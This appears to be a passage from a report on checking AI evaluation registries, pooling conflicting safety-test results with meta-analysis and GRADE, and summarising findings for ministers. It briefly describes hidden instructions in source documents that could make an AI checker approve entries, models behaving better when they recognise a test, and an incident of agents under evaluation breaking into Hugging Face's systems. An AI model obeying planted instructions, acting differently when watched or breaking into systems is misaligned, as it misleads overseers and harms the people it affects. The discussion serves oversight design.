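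If the two checkers instead rejected 6 different entries each, they would still agree on 94 per cent of entries, but kappa would be slightly below zero. The body would then need to clarify its criteria before relying on either checker.

Checkers can reach high kappas when the criteria are clear. Two of Reuel's colleagues sorted 730 published recommendations on AI evaluation into categories, with kappas between 0.865 and 0.895. But kappa measures only consistency, so two checkers who have learned the same wrong rule will still get a perfect score.

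### AI as the checker

An AI model can compare an entry with its source document in seconds, so the body could check all 5,000 entries this way instead of 500. *Reliability and Efficiency of the CAPRI-3 Metastatic Prostate Cancer Registry* describes a cautious approach in which software extracts data from patients' records and trained staff check the fields that the software got wrong too often in a pilot.

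AI checkers can fail in ways that human checkers don't. For example, a supplier could hide instructions in a source document to make the model approve the entry. The checker may also run on the same model as the system it is checking, and so make the same mistakes. If a benefit-claims system mistakes fortnightly wages for monthly ones, the checker could misread the same payslip and mark the wrong answer as correct.

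Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- *Control* ranges from a developer that reviews itself to an auditor that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access.
- *Shared components* covers the model, training data, tools, safeguards and computers that the checker has in common with the system. A person or a conventional program that repeats the check gets a 3.
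- *Evidence* ranges from the system's own account of what it did to records from protected hardware that its operator can't falsify.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for control, shared components and evidence. For example, an audit by an outside firm that the developer pays gets a 2 for control. If the firm uses the developer's model as its checker and relies on the developer's logs, the audit gets a 0 for shared components and a 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0.

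Ghanem and Al-Bander are so strict because a checker is less useful the more it shares the system's mistakes. Suppose the system and the checker each miss a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The probability that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 20 per cent, this is 4 per cent when their misses are unrelated, 12 per cent when ρ is 0.5, and 20 per cent when they always miss the same faults, in which case the checker is useless.

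Extra checkers help little when they are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, n checkers are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, nine checkers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Using models from different companies does not solve the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes.

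By one calculation, a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure is modelled rather than measured. It assumes that 90 per cent of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, and that the internal team reports a problem 60 per cent of the time. Different assumptions would change the percentage, but using a second agent from the same family would still be risky.

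The lowest-grade rule seems too strict for some of a registry's work. A checker that uses the same model as the system it is checking can still notice that an entry lists 96 per cent where the test report has 69. Sharing a model matters much more when the checker has to judge whether the system's answers were right, so the body should use people or a very different model for that.

Even genuine records can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 web addresses. Its operator had to exclude 82 of them because the software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped exactly at its download limit. An AI checker that receives half of a test report may approve an entry without seeing any failed runs in the other half. The record of each check should therefore include whether the software read the whole document.

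The body also needs to know how many errors get past its AI checker. People could check 60 randomly chosen entries that the AI has approved, which would take about 120 hours. If they find no errors, the body can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the approved entries are wrong.

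## How evidence from many evaluations is weighed

Accurate registry entries can still disagree. Suppose the labour ministry also wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions. It finds three entries on how often the underlying model complies with harmful requests, such as helping to forge a payslip. Each evaluator sent the model 200 requests, and it complied with 4 per cent of them in the first evaluation, 9 per cent in the second and 22 per cent in the third. The developer will quote the first figure and its competitors the third, so somebody has to weigh all three by rules set before anyone saw the results.

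### The steps of a systematic review

Medicine uses systematic reviews for this. Cochrane's *Exploring heterogeneity* (2022), a set of training slides, lists ten steps, from defining the question to updating the review. For the chatbot, they would come down to these:

1. The reviewers define the question: how often does this version of the model, with its safeguards on, give usable help with harmful requests?
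2. They publish a protocol, which is a plan stating which evaluations they will accept, how they will combine results and which differences between evaluations they will examine.
3. They search registries, papers and developers' reports, ask evaluators for unpublished tests, and record their search terms and dates so that others can repeat the search.
4. Two people separately decide whether each evaluation meets the criteria, and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third person.
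5. They extract the data and assess each evaluation's risk of bias, meaning the ways in which its design could have pushed the result up or down.
6. They combine the results, if the evaluations are similar enough.
7. They rate the certainty of each finding.
8. They update the review when new evidence could change it.

Two people screening the evaluations will miss far fewer relevant ones than one person would. If each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the relevant evaluations, and their mistakes are independent, both will reject only 1 per cent.

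The order of the steps also matters. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) covers the statistics of step 6, and its first section is called "Do not start here!" Deeks and colleagues also warn against excluding studies because of their results, since an outlier nearly always differs from the other studies in some way.

### Three results and their average

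The usual way to combine results is *inverse-variance pooling*, which gives more weight to more precise results:

p̄ = Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the compliance rate that evaluator i found, SEᵢ is its standard error, wᵢ is its weight, Σ means the sum over all evaluators, and p̄ is the pooled rate.

| Evaluator | Compliance rate | Standard error | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
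| First | 4% | 1.4 points | 59% |
| Second | 9% | 2.0 points | 28% |
| Third | 22% | 2.9 points | 13% |

The pooled rate is 7.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 5.7 to 9.9. This looks precise, but two of the three results lie outside the range. To see whether chance could explain the spread, reviewers calculate two more quantities:

Q = Σwᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)²

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Q is the sum of the squared distances between each result and the pooled rate, each multiplied by its weight, and k is the number of evaluators. If the evaluators differed only by chance, Q would be about k − 1, which is 2. Here it is 31.4, so I² is (31.4 − 2)/31.4, or 94 per cent. I² estimates how much of the variation between results comes from real differences (*heterogeneity*) rather than chance. As a rough guide, Deeks and colleagues call anything above 75 per cent considerable, but they warn against relying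 on simple thresholds.

I² is a percentage of the variation and doesn't show how far apart the results are, although Cochrane says users often read it that way. If each evaluator had sent only 20 requests and the model had complied with 1, 2 and 4 of them, the rates would be 5, 10 and 20 per cent. That is nearly as wide a spread, but I² would be only 9 per cent, because chance could easily produce it. A low I² from small tests therefore isn't good evidence that evaluators agree. In *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses*, I² was zero for 250 of 509 Cochrane analyses.

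The average also depends heavily on the method. All three evaluators sent 200 requests, but the first gets 59 per cent of the weight because a rate near zero has a smaller standard error. If the reviewers add up the requests, the model complied with 70 out of 600, or 11.7 per cent. If they pool the log odds, as statisticians often do with percentages, they get 14.0 per cent. A developer could choose the lowest of these averages without breaking any statistical rule, which is a good reason to specify the method in the protocol.

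A *random-effects* analysis assumes that the evaluators measured different but related rates. It adds the estimated variance between evaluators, τ², to each result's own variance, so the weights become 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²). One common estimate is:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

Here τ is about 7.7 percentage points and the average rises to 11.3 per cent. With the adjustment that Cochrane's software suggests for three or more results that disagree, the 95 per cent range runs from below zero to 34 per cent. A compliance rate can't be negative, so the range mainly shows that three conflicting results give very little information about an average.

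Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers to check the data first, and to consider not pooling when results vary this much. The next step is to find out why the evaluators disagree. Suppose they exchange transcripts and discover that the third evaluator counted partial answers as compliance. Under the others' scoring rule, 24 of its 44 cases no longer count and its rate falls to 10 per cent, but I² falls only to 73 per cent. The remaining disagreement might come from differences in the wording of the requests, the model's settings, or an update to the model between the tests.

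Reviewers should treat an explanation they think of after seeing the results as a guess. In medicine, testing it could take another trial and several years. Here the evaluators might finish within a week. They could run all three sets of requests on two versions of the model, each with two settings, and score every answer by both rules. That would take 12 runs of 200 requests each. Until this is done, three separate results and a list of likely causes are more useful to the ministry than the combined figure of 7.8 per cent.

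### How GRADE rates certainty

Cochrane rates certainty with GRADE, a system that more than 100 organisations have adopted, including the World Health Organization. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain that certainty means how confident one can be that an estimate is close to the quantity of interest. There are four levels:

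| Level | Where the true value lies |
|---|---|
| High | Very probably close to the estimate |
| Moderate | Probably close, but possibly quite different |
| Low | Possibly very different |
| Very low | Probably very different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from other studies starts with a low one. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness (the studies answer a somewhat different question), imprecision and publication bias. Each reason usually lowers the rating by one level, or by two if the problem is very serious.

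Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately. In a review of compression stockings for long flights, nine trials gave high-certainty evidence that stockings reduce symptomless blood clots, from about 10 to 1 per 1,000 low-risk passengers. The evidence that stockings reduce swelling was of low certainty, because nobody had validated the measurement or kept the people taking it from knowing who wore stockings.

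Three things can raise a rating, mostly for non-randomised studies. The first is a large effect, such as the roughly two-thirds lower odds of head injury among cyclists who wear helmets. The second is a *dose-response* pattern, where more of the cause goes with more of the effect. The third is that the likely biases would make the effect look smaller than it is. For example, death rates were higher in American for-profit hospitals than in non-profit ones, even though the non-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients.

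### Rating the chatbot tests

Suppose the ministry asks how often its chatbot would comply with harmful requests from the public. A strict reviewer might rate the evidence like this:

| Reason | What the reviewer finds | Levels lost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The developer saw the first evaluator's requests in advance | 1 |
| Inconsistency | Rates run from 4 to 22 per cent, mostly unexplained | 1 |
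| Indirectness | Researchers wrote the requests, and the developer has since updated the model | 1 or 2 |
| Imprecision | Each result is uncertain by only 3 to 6 points | 0 |
| Publication bias | Nobody knows how many tests went unpublished | 1 |

Even if the rating starts at high, it ends at very low, the bottom of the scale. The starting level is debatable, because GRADE's division into randomised and other studies suits comparisons of treatments, and a compliance rate is not a comparison. GRADE's separate guidance for estimates of how often something happens seems the right choice here, and it allows good evidence to start at high without randomisation. If the question were whether a new safeguard works, evaluators could easily randomise whether each request goes to the model with or without the safeguard.

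*Risk of bias* applies well to AI evaluations. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) points out that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests. Memorised answers and graders who know which model they are grading are also sources of bias. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves better, sending it more requests won't help, because every repetition has the same bias.

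*Inconsistency* also fits AI evaluations well, and evaluators can often quickly test their explanations for why results differ. *Imprecision* is the cheapest problem to fix, because 2,000 requests cost little more than 200. The reviewer shouldn't take off a level for imprecision because the random-effects range is very wide, since that width comes from disagreement already marked down under inconsistency.

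*Indirectness* is hard to apply to AI models because a developer may replace a model within months, whereas a drug stays the same molecule for decades. If every update lowered a finding's rating by one level, almost any finding would be rated very low within a year, whether or not the updates mattered. Ignoring updates would be just as bad. The body could instead require a small bridging test, in which an evaluator runs 200 of the old requests on both versions. The old rating would lapse unless the answers were about the same.

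Laboratory tests are also a substitute for observing real use. Even if a model helps a claimant forge a payslip, the fraud succeeds only if the payslip gets past a caseworker. The UN panel wants evaluators to assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, not just the model. The ministry's chatbot would have its own instructions and filters, which none of the three evaluators tested. GRADE treats such substitutes as indirect evidence, and an extra test can't always solve that problem. The ministry would have to study real conversations after launch.

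*Publication bias* is the hardest to judge. Medical reviewers check whether small studies with disappointing results seem to be missing, but three results are too few to show such a pattern. Reviewers also suspect bias when the evidence consists of many small, industry-funded studies. Schünemann and colleagues mention 14 studies of a haemorrhoid treatment that reported large benefits but had only 1,432 patients in total. By that standard, much of the evidence on AI looks suspicious. The body could lower the rating by one level unless the evaluator registered the test in advance, which would also give developers a reason to register.

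The reasons for raising a rating are also useful for AI. If a trick raises compliance from 4 to 60 per cent, differences in scoring are unlikely to explain the increase. A compliance rate that climbs steadily as users make more attempts is a dose-response pattern. And if a model complies even though it has recognised the test, the bias probably lowers the measured rate, so the true rate in ordinary use may be higher.

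### How the International AI Safety Report is made

AI is too broad a subject for a single systematic review. The main attempt at a broad assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty nations commissioned it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first full report, by 96 experts, came out on 29 January 2025.

The newest edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is from February 2026. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), more than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The independent experts had full discretion over the content. A writing team drafts the chapters, and the advisers and outside reviewers, including companies and civil society groups, comment on them. The report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according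 to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the same name by the British research institute BISI.

| | Systematic review | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One narrow question | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| Choice of studies | Published search and criteria | Experts' knowledge of the field |
| Combining results | A formula, where the studies allow it | Written judgement |
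| Certainty | A grade for each outcome | Described in words |
| Updates | When new studies appear | New editions, with shorter updates between them |

The writers also accept work that hasn't been peer reviewed if it seems good enough, for example if it describes its methods clearly and answers likely objections. They have little choice, because much of the important evidence on AI appears first in company reports and preprints. But without a published search, an outsider can't tell whether the experts rejected a missing study, overlooked it or had no room for it. Good reviewers make an oversight less likely, but they don't make the choice of studies repeatable.

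Every edition also needs a cut-off date. Writing for the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a separate note about it. The team then began publishing "key updates" between editions. The first update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second edition was ten months old by December 2026.

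### The UN panel's first reports

The United Nations now has its own standing panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed 40 experts to three-year terms. They first met in March and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

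Three months is too short for systematic reviews, and the panel's account of its process describes meetings but no method for finding or grading evidence. The preliminary report does list subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and on economy-wide productivity. This list is useful to a minister, who might otherwise accept a confident forecast without question.

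One passage on jobs shows what a formal method would add. The panel cites an American study in which employment fell by roughly 15 per cent, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It contrasts this with Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages, and treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That explanation may be right, but the American figure covers one age group in certain occupations, so the studies may have measured different things. A reviewer would have to compare similar workers in both countries over the same period before attributing the difference to Danish institutions.

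The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also issue short thematic briefs. The first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, came out on 21 September 2026 as an "advance unedited version". It concerns an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel blames neglected cybersecurity practices but says current training methods are the more serious concern.

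Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel chose this case. They argue that it treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model, and they call the panel structurally opaque. Their criticism of the choice is fair, because the panel could have answered it by publishing criteria for selecting topics. GRADE would normally rate a single case report very low as evidence of how often something happens, but one well-documented case is enough to prove that it *can* happen, so the brief is well supported on that point. We can't tell from the incident alone whether training or security is more to blame.

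The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are not fully independent of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel's report cites the International AI Safety Report for several claims. When they agree, they may well be right, but they rely partly on the same people and studies.

### Reviews that stay up to date

Systematic reviews are slow. Borah and colleagues (2017) found that 195 registered medical reviews took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication. A developer that released a major model every two months would release seven or eight in that time.

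A *living review* is a systematic review that reviewers keep updating as studies appear. They might search every month and publish a new version when a result changes the estimate or its certainty. The effort is worthwhile only if a decision depends on the answer, the evidence is still uncertain and new studies are likely. The chatbot question meets all three conditions, but many other questions don't.

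If the monthly search finds 600 records, two people who each spend a minute on every record need 20 hours in total. If 10 of the records are relevant evaluations, and two people each spend three hours per evaluation extracting the data and judging the risk of bias, that takes another 60 hours. The total for a single question is 80 hours a month, about half of one person's job.

AI tools can take over some of this work. According to the UN panel's report, they can reduce screening work by roughly 60 per cent in some settings, a figure that apparently rests on a 2024 study in a dental journal. In this example, that would save 12 of the 80 hours, because most of the work comes after screening.

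Newer tools also do the later steps. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, used AI to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which they estimated would normally take about 12 person-years. In their tests, the system found 96.7 per cent of the relevant studies, against 81.7 per cent for pairs of human reviewers. It extracted data with 93.1 per cent accuracy, against 79.7 per cent for the humans.

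These results are impressive, and models have improved since. However, medical papers follow fairly standard formats, while AI evaluations appear in blog posts, company reports and spreadsheets, often without the model's exact version. Cochrane and three other evidence organisations said in 2025 that reviewers may use AI but must report it and remain responsible for the review. In a living review of AI evaluations, software could sensibly do the searching and extraction every month, while people check a random sample and decide the certainty ratings.

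Frequent updates also raise the risk of false alarms. If two models are equally safe, a test at the usual 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference between them. If reviewers run the test at each of ten equally spaced updates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent. The protocol should therefore set either a stricter level for repeated tests or a minimum size for differences reported to the ministry.

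A living review of AI should also keep separate estimates for each model version and archive results for withdrawn models, unless a bridging test shows that the results still apply. Otherwise the average would become more precise every month while describing systems that fewer and fewer people use.

### The objection that grading delays action

If strict reviewers rate nearly all evidence on AI risks as low or very low, officials may decide to wait for better evidence. The UN panel calls this danger an "evidence dilemma", because by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. A developer that wants to avoid regulation could cite the ratings for years to argue against it.

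AI evaluators can randomise, repeat tests and collect thousands of answers in a day, so they can often reach high certainty on a narrow question, such as whether one version complied with a given set of requests more often than another. Certainty drops when someone uses the result to predict what the public will experience next year. Reviewers who rate certainty separately for the narrow question and the prediction will give officials at least one firm finding.

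The main reply is that certainty and urgency are separate judgements. Under GRADE, medical guideline writers first rate the evidence and then decide how strongly to recommend a treatment, taking benefits, harms and costs into account. A simple rule for a precaution is to act when p × L > C, where p is the probability that the harm is real, L is the loss the precaution would prevent, and C is its cost. Suppose that delaying the chatbot by a month to test it properly costs €100,000, and that launching it with a serious fault would cost €2 million. The delay is worth it if the probability of such a fault is above 5 per cent, so the ministry doesn't need high-certainty evidence to justify it.

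The reply depends on officials making the second judgement, and some will stop reading at "very low". The body can make this less likely by publishing, beside each rating, why it was lowered, which test would raise it and how long that test would take. Officials would then know what they would gain by waiting. For the chatbot, a week of shared testing would probably resolve the inconsistency, while evidence from real use would take months.

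A very low rating doesn't favour the developer either. If the three tests can't show that the chatbot often helps with fraud, they also can't show that it rarely does, so the developer's figure of 4 per cent deserves no more confidence than the figure of 22 per cent.

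## How findings are written up for decision-makers

A minister who signs a chatbot contract will probably not read a review with three conflicting results and a table of reasons for low certainty. Somebody has to summarise it in a page or less, and may unintentionally change the finding. Researchers in medicine and climate science have tested how readers understand such summaries, and the wording has caused public arguments in both fields.

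### Three test results in 120 words

Every Cochrane review has a plain summary. Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes (2022), in *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary*, set a length of 400 to 850 words and a fixed order. The title asks the review's question. Two or three key messages follow, then what the reviewers did and found, the weaknesses of the evidence, and the month and year of the search. Writers should leave out confidence intervals and terms such as "low-certainty evidence", because readers told Cochrane that they found these terms hard to understand. The verb shows the certainty instead:

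| Certainty | If the treatment seems to help | If it seems to do very little |
|---|---|---|
| High | "reduces" | "makes little to no difference" |
| Moderate | "probably reduces" | "probably makes little to no difference" |
| Low | "may reduce" | "may make little to no difference" |
| Very low | "It is unclear if…" | "It is unclear if…" |

Fixed phrases prevent writers from making a weak result sound stronger by choosing a livelier verb, but they are hard to translate. Pitcher and colleagues acknowledge that "probably" has no unique translation in Chinese and that "may" has at least three in French.

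A summary of the three chatbot tests might read:

> **How often would the ministry's chatbot help with harmful requests?**
>
> It is unclear how often the chatbot would help people with harmful requests, such as forging a payslip, because the tests so far disagree and nobody has tested the chatbot itself. Three evaluators each sent 200 requests to the AI model behind it, and the model helped with 8, 18 and 44 respectively. The third evaluator also counted partial answers; without these, its figure is 20. The developer saw the first evaluator's requests in advance and has since updated the model. Other tests may have gone unpublished. No evaluator tested the ministry's own filters or studied whether forged payslips get past caseworkers. The reviewers searched for tests in November 2026.

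Some people will read only the first sentence, so it states that the question has no answer yet and gives the reason, as Pitcher and colleagues advise. For very low certainty, Cochrane also allows "may…, but we are very uncertain about the results". That wording is riskier here because a press officer can easily cut the second half.

The summary gives three counts and no average, because readers would probably remember only the average. It gives both 44 and 20 for the third evaluator so that nobody can accuse the writer of hiding the worst result. It mentions the developer's early look at the requests alongside the results of the evaluator concerned, whose figure was the lowest. Cochrane's writers also report who funded the studies, so if the developer had paid for any of these tests, the summary would need to say so.

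### How people read "very likely"

Fixed phrases work only if readers understand them as the writers do. The IPCC has a similar scale for the probability of an outcome, in which "likely" means above 66 per cent and "very likely" above 90. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes an experiment on this scale with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One randomly assigned group also got the IPCC's table of definitions, and the other saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

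| Term | IPCC's meaning | Estimates within that range, with a separate table | Estimates within that range, with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

According to Fordham University, where Budescu teaches, the vast majority of people in his study took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent. A minister who reads it that way thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the event won't happen, when the scientists put that chance below 10 per cent.

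Putting numbers in the sentence roughly doubled the correct readings of the two extreme terms, but about 60 per cent of estimates still fell outside the printed range. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reported that one of the researchers thought people let their opinions affect how they interpret what they read. Numbers are therefore worth adding, but they won't persuade a reader who already distrusts the source.

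Budescu also suggested changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. His team worked out new boundaries from American answers and applied them to answers from Australia and Britain. About 40 per cent of these then fell within the intended range, compared with 26 per cent under the IPCC's definitions. Readers had not understood the sentences any better, since only the boundaries had changed. But a new body with no established scale could choose boundaries that suit its readers.

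Negative wording may also cause problems. The IPCC recommends "unlikely" over "a small probability" for low-probability outcomes, but Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*.

Cochrane uses "probably" to describe confidence in a finding, and the word has no corresponding percentage to put in brackets. Writers can instead add the number of people affected. In one of Pitcher and colleagues' examples, 10 in 100 people might stop smoking with nicotine e-cigarettes, compared with 6 in 100 with nicotine replacement therapy.

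### Whether summaries change decisions

For Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, the search produced 10,113 records but only six completed randomised trials:

| Participants | What the trial compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian public health departments | A research database alone, with emailed summaries, or with emails and a full-time adviser | No significant gain in reported use of evidence after 18 months, but the email group added 1.67 policies or programmes on average |
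| US state legislators and officials | Briefs on breast screening built around data or a personal story | With state-level figures, legislators preferred data (4.1 against 3.1 out of 5) and their staff preferred the story (3.4 against 2.5) |
| Readers of policy briefs on development | One brief, with or without an expert's commentary | People without an opinion formed one, and the others kept theirs |
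| Kenyan health professionals | A full review, a review with a results table, or a short summary leading to the full review | No clear difference in correct answers, but readers rated the short-summary format more useful than the review alone |
| Health professionals and guideline writers | An old and a new results table | 63 percentage points more correct answers about the difference in risk with the new table |
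| A panel writing guidelines on blood clots | Two versions of a results table | 95 per cent against 54 per cent understood the range of the likely effect |

The last two results are large but narrow. The new table in the fifth trial had a column for the difference in risk, so readers no longer had to subtract. Showing the difference is still useful for anyone comparing two suppliers' error rates. The evidence on whether officials act on summaries is weak. Only 35 per cent of the American officials responded, and half the readers of the development briefs dropped out before the first follow-up.

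Graphic design seems to make little difference to how much readers learn from a summary. In a trial included in *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, patients had a median score of 7 out of 10 on a knowledge test whether they had read an infographic or a plain summary. Doctors had a median score of 8 whether they had read the infographic, the plain summary or the scientific abstract.

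*Evidence summaries tailored to health policy-makers in low- and middle-income countries* reports on 21 user tests in six countries. Policymakers liked short summaries with the key messages at the top, but they had a poor understanding of what a systematic review is, and some struggled with the numbers. Ministry officials reading about AI evaluations may not know what a systematic review is either, so the independent body should explain briefly that the reviewers looked for every test, including those with unfavourable results.

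### The mask review

In January 2023 Cochrane published an update, by Tom Jefferson of Oxford University and 11 colleagues, of its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. The updated review covered 78 randomised trials, ten of which compared masks with no masks in the community. Cochrane's *Do physical measures such as hand-washing or wearing masks…* contains the abstract and the plain summary.

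The risk ratio for laboratory-confirmed infections was 1.01, with a 95 per cent range of 0.72 to 1.42. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the mask groups and people without masks. If 100 in every 1,000 people without masks caught flu or Covid-19, between 72 and 142 in every 1,000 could catch it in the mask groups. The ratio for flu-like illness was 0.95, with a range of 0.84 to 1.09.

Readers of the plain-language summary of a Cochrane review on masks first saw a key message that the authors were "uncertain" whether masks help. Further down, they read that masks "may" make little to no difference to flu-like illness and "probably" make little or no difference to confirmed infections. The abstract used "probably" for both results and rated the certainty of both as moderate, although "may" is Cochrane's word for low certainty. People could therefore quote different levels of certainty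 from the same review.

Many chose the strongest interpretation. Scientific American's *What Went Wrong with a Highly Publicized COVID Mask Analysis?* recounts that a New York Times column by Bret Stephens ran under the headline "The Mask Mandates Did Nothing". But the trials had not tested mandates, since participants were free not to wear the masks. Jefferson himself went further than the review's text, telling the journalist Maryanne Demasi that there was "just no evidence" that masks "make any difference. Full stop."

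Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. In FactCheck.org's *What the Cochrane Review Says About Masks For COVID-19* (2023), Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, pointed out that the review's two ranges include reductions of 16 and 28 per cent, which are too large to call little or no difference. He thinks community masking cuts transmission by 10 to 20 per cent and that the review is fully compatible with this. Other experts told FactCheck.org that the review was well done but that its message should have been that the effect is uncertain.

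Cochrane's phrase table is partly to blame. It has a rule for calling imprecise results "unclear" when the best estimate is a large effect, but no such rule for imprecise estimates near zero. Jefferson and his colleagues had rated the evidence as moderate and the effect as close to nothing, so they used the table's phrase for that combination.

A standing body could close this gap by deciding in the protocol what size of effect would matter. If it chose a 10 per cent change, the writer could use "little or no difference" only when the whole range lay between 0.9 and 1.1. Under that rule, both mask results would have been "unclear".

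The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests to a model without a new safeguard and 200 to the model with it. The model complies with 12 requests without the safeguard and 10 with it. A competitor could announce that there is no evidence that the safeguard works, but it might have cut compliance by as much as 5.5 percentage points or raised it by as much as 3.5. If the evaluator had sent 20,000 requests to each version and found compliance rates of 6.0 per cent without the safeguard and 5.9 per cent with it, any effect would almost certainly be smaller than 0.6 points, which would be evidence that the safeguard does very little.

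In March 2023, Karla Soares-Weiser, the editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, responded with Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review*. She called "masks don't work" an inaccurate reading of inconclusive results and apologised for the wording of the plain summary. She also noted that the trials tested efforts to get people to wear masks. In the trial with the most weight, 42.3 per cent of people in the mask group wore one, against 13.3 per cent in the comparison group. An AI trial could have the same problem. If a ministry tells caseworkers to check every flagged claim and only four in ten do, the trial will measure the effect of the instruction and provide much weaker evidence about whether checking works.

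Jefferson objected that Soares-Weiser had given the authors little notice and had not consulted them. "We do not change our reviews on the basis of what the media wants," he told Demasi in *Did Cochrane sacrifice its researchers to appease critics?*, an article sympathetic to him. He said the authors decided what went into the review because they held the copyright. Demasi also reported that some people on social media took the statement for a retraction. In June 2024 Cochrane announced that it was no longer seeking changes to the plain summary or the abstract.

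Soares-Weiser was right about the finding, but Jefferson's complaint about the procedure was fair. For 15 months, readers had a summary that its publisher had apologised for but could not change. A standing body should therefore own the text of its summaries and decide in advance how it will correct them. It should give reviewers a short deadline to reply and note any disagreement next to the corrected sentence.

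Better wording would not fix every unhelpful summary. *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence* (2026) examined 66 systematic reviews of masks and traced "bland and unhelpful summary statements" to earlier decisions, such as leaving out all observational studies or pooling studies of different designs. A summary writer can't repair a review that asked too narrow a question, but can tell readers which kinds of evidence the reviewers left out.

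### When governments approve the text

At Cochrane, the argument was between an editor and the authors. The IPCC gives governments a say over every sentence of its summary for policymakers. The scientists write a draft, revise it after expert and government review, and send governments the final draft for one more round of written comments (IPCC, 2024). Delegates and scientists then meet and go through it line by line until they reach consensus. The session takes about a week and often runs through the night, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*

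Governments have less control over the long report behind the summary. They accept it as a whole, without discussing each line. Afterwards the scientists can make only minor editorial changes and those needed for consistency with the approved summary (IPCC, 2024), which they must list in writing. Diplomats negotiate the summary, but as a safeguard the report's authors decide whether each amendment to the report is scientifically correct, as Climate Service Center's *IPCC AR6 made easy* explains.

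A government can therefore block a sentence that the authors consider true, though it can't insert one they consider false. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell that anything is missing. When governments were approving the 2023 synthesis report, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to a journalist quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

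A government whose delegation has agreed to every sentence of an IPCC summary can't easily disown it or call the science unsettled. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) describe this joint ownership as a defining feature of the process in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They also found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer, which gives busy readers more to get through.

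Governments' nominees can comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but the experts decide what it says. No country can remove a sentence, but because governments haven't formally agreed to the text, a minister can welcome the report and still ignore its findings.

For AI, the experts' model seems better, mainly because it is faster. A living review may need a new summary every month, and governments can't hold a week-long negotiation each time. Some governments also have large AI developers at home or use the systems under review, which gives them reasons to object to particular sentences. A standing body could still get some of the benefit of the IPCC's process by asking governments to respond publicly within, say, 60 days, either accepting each main finding or explaining why they dispute it. This would put governments on record without giving them a veto. The body should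 also publish their comments on the draft, with its replies, as the IPCC does for comments on earlier drafts.

### Two summaries for AI policymakers

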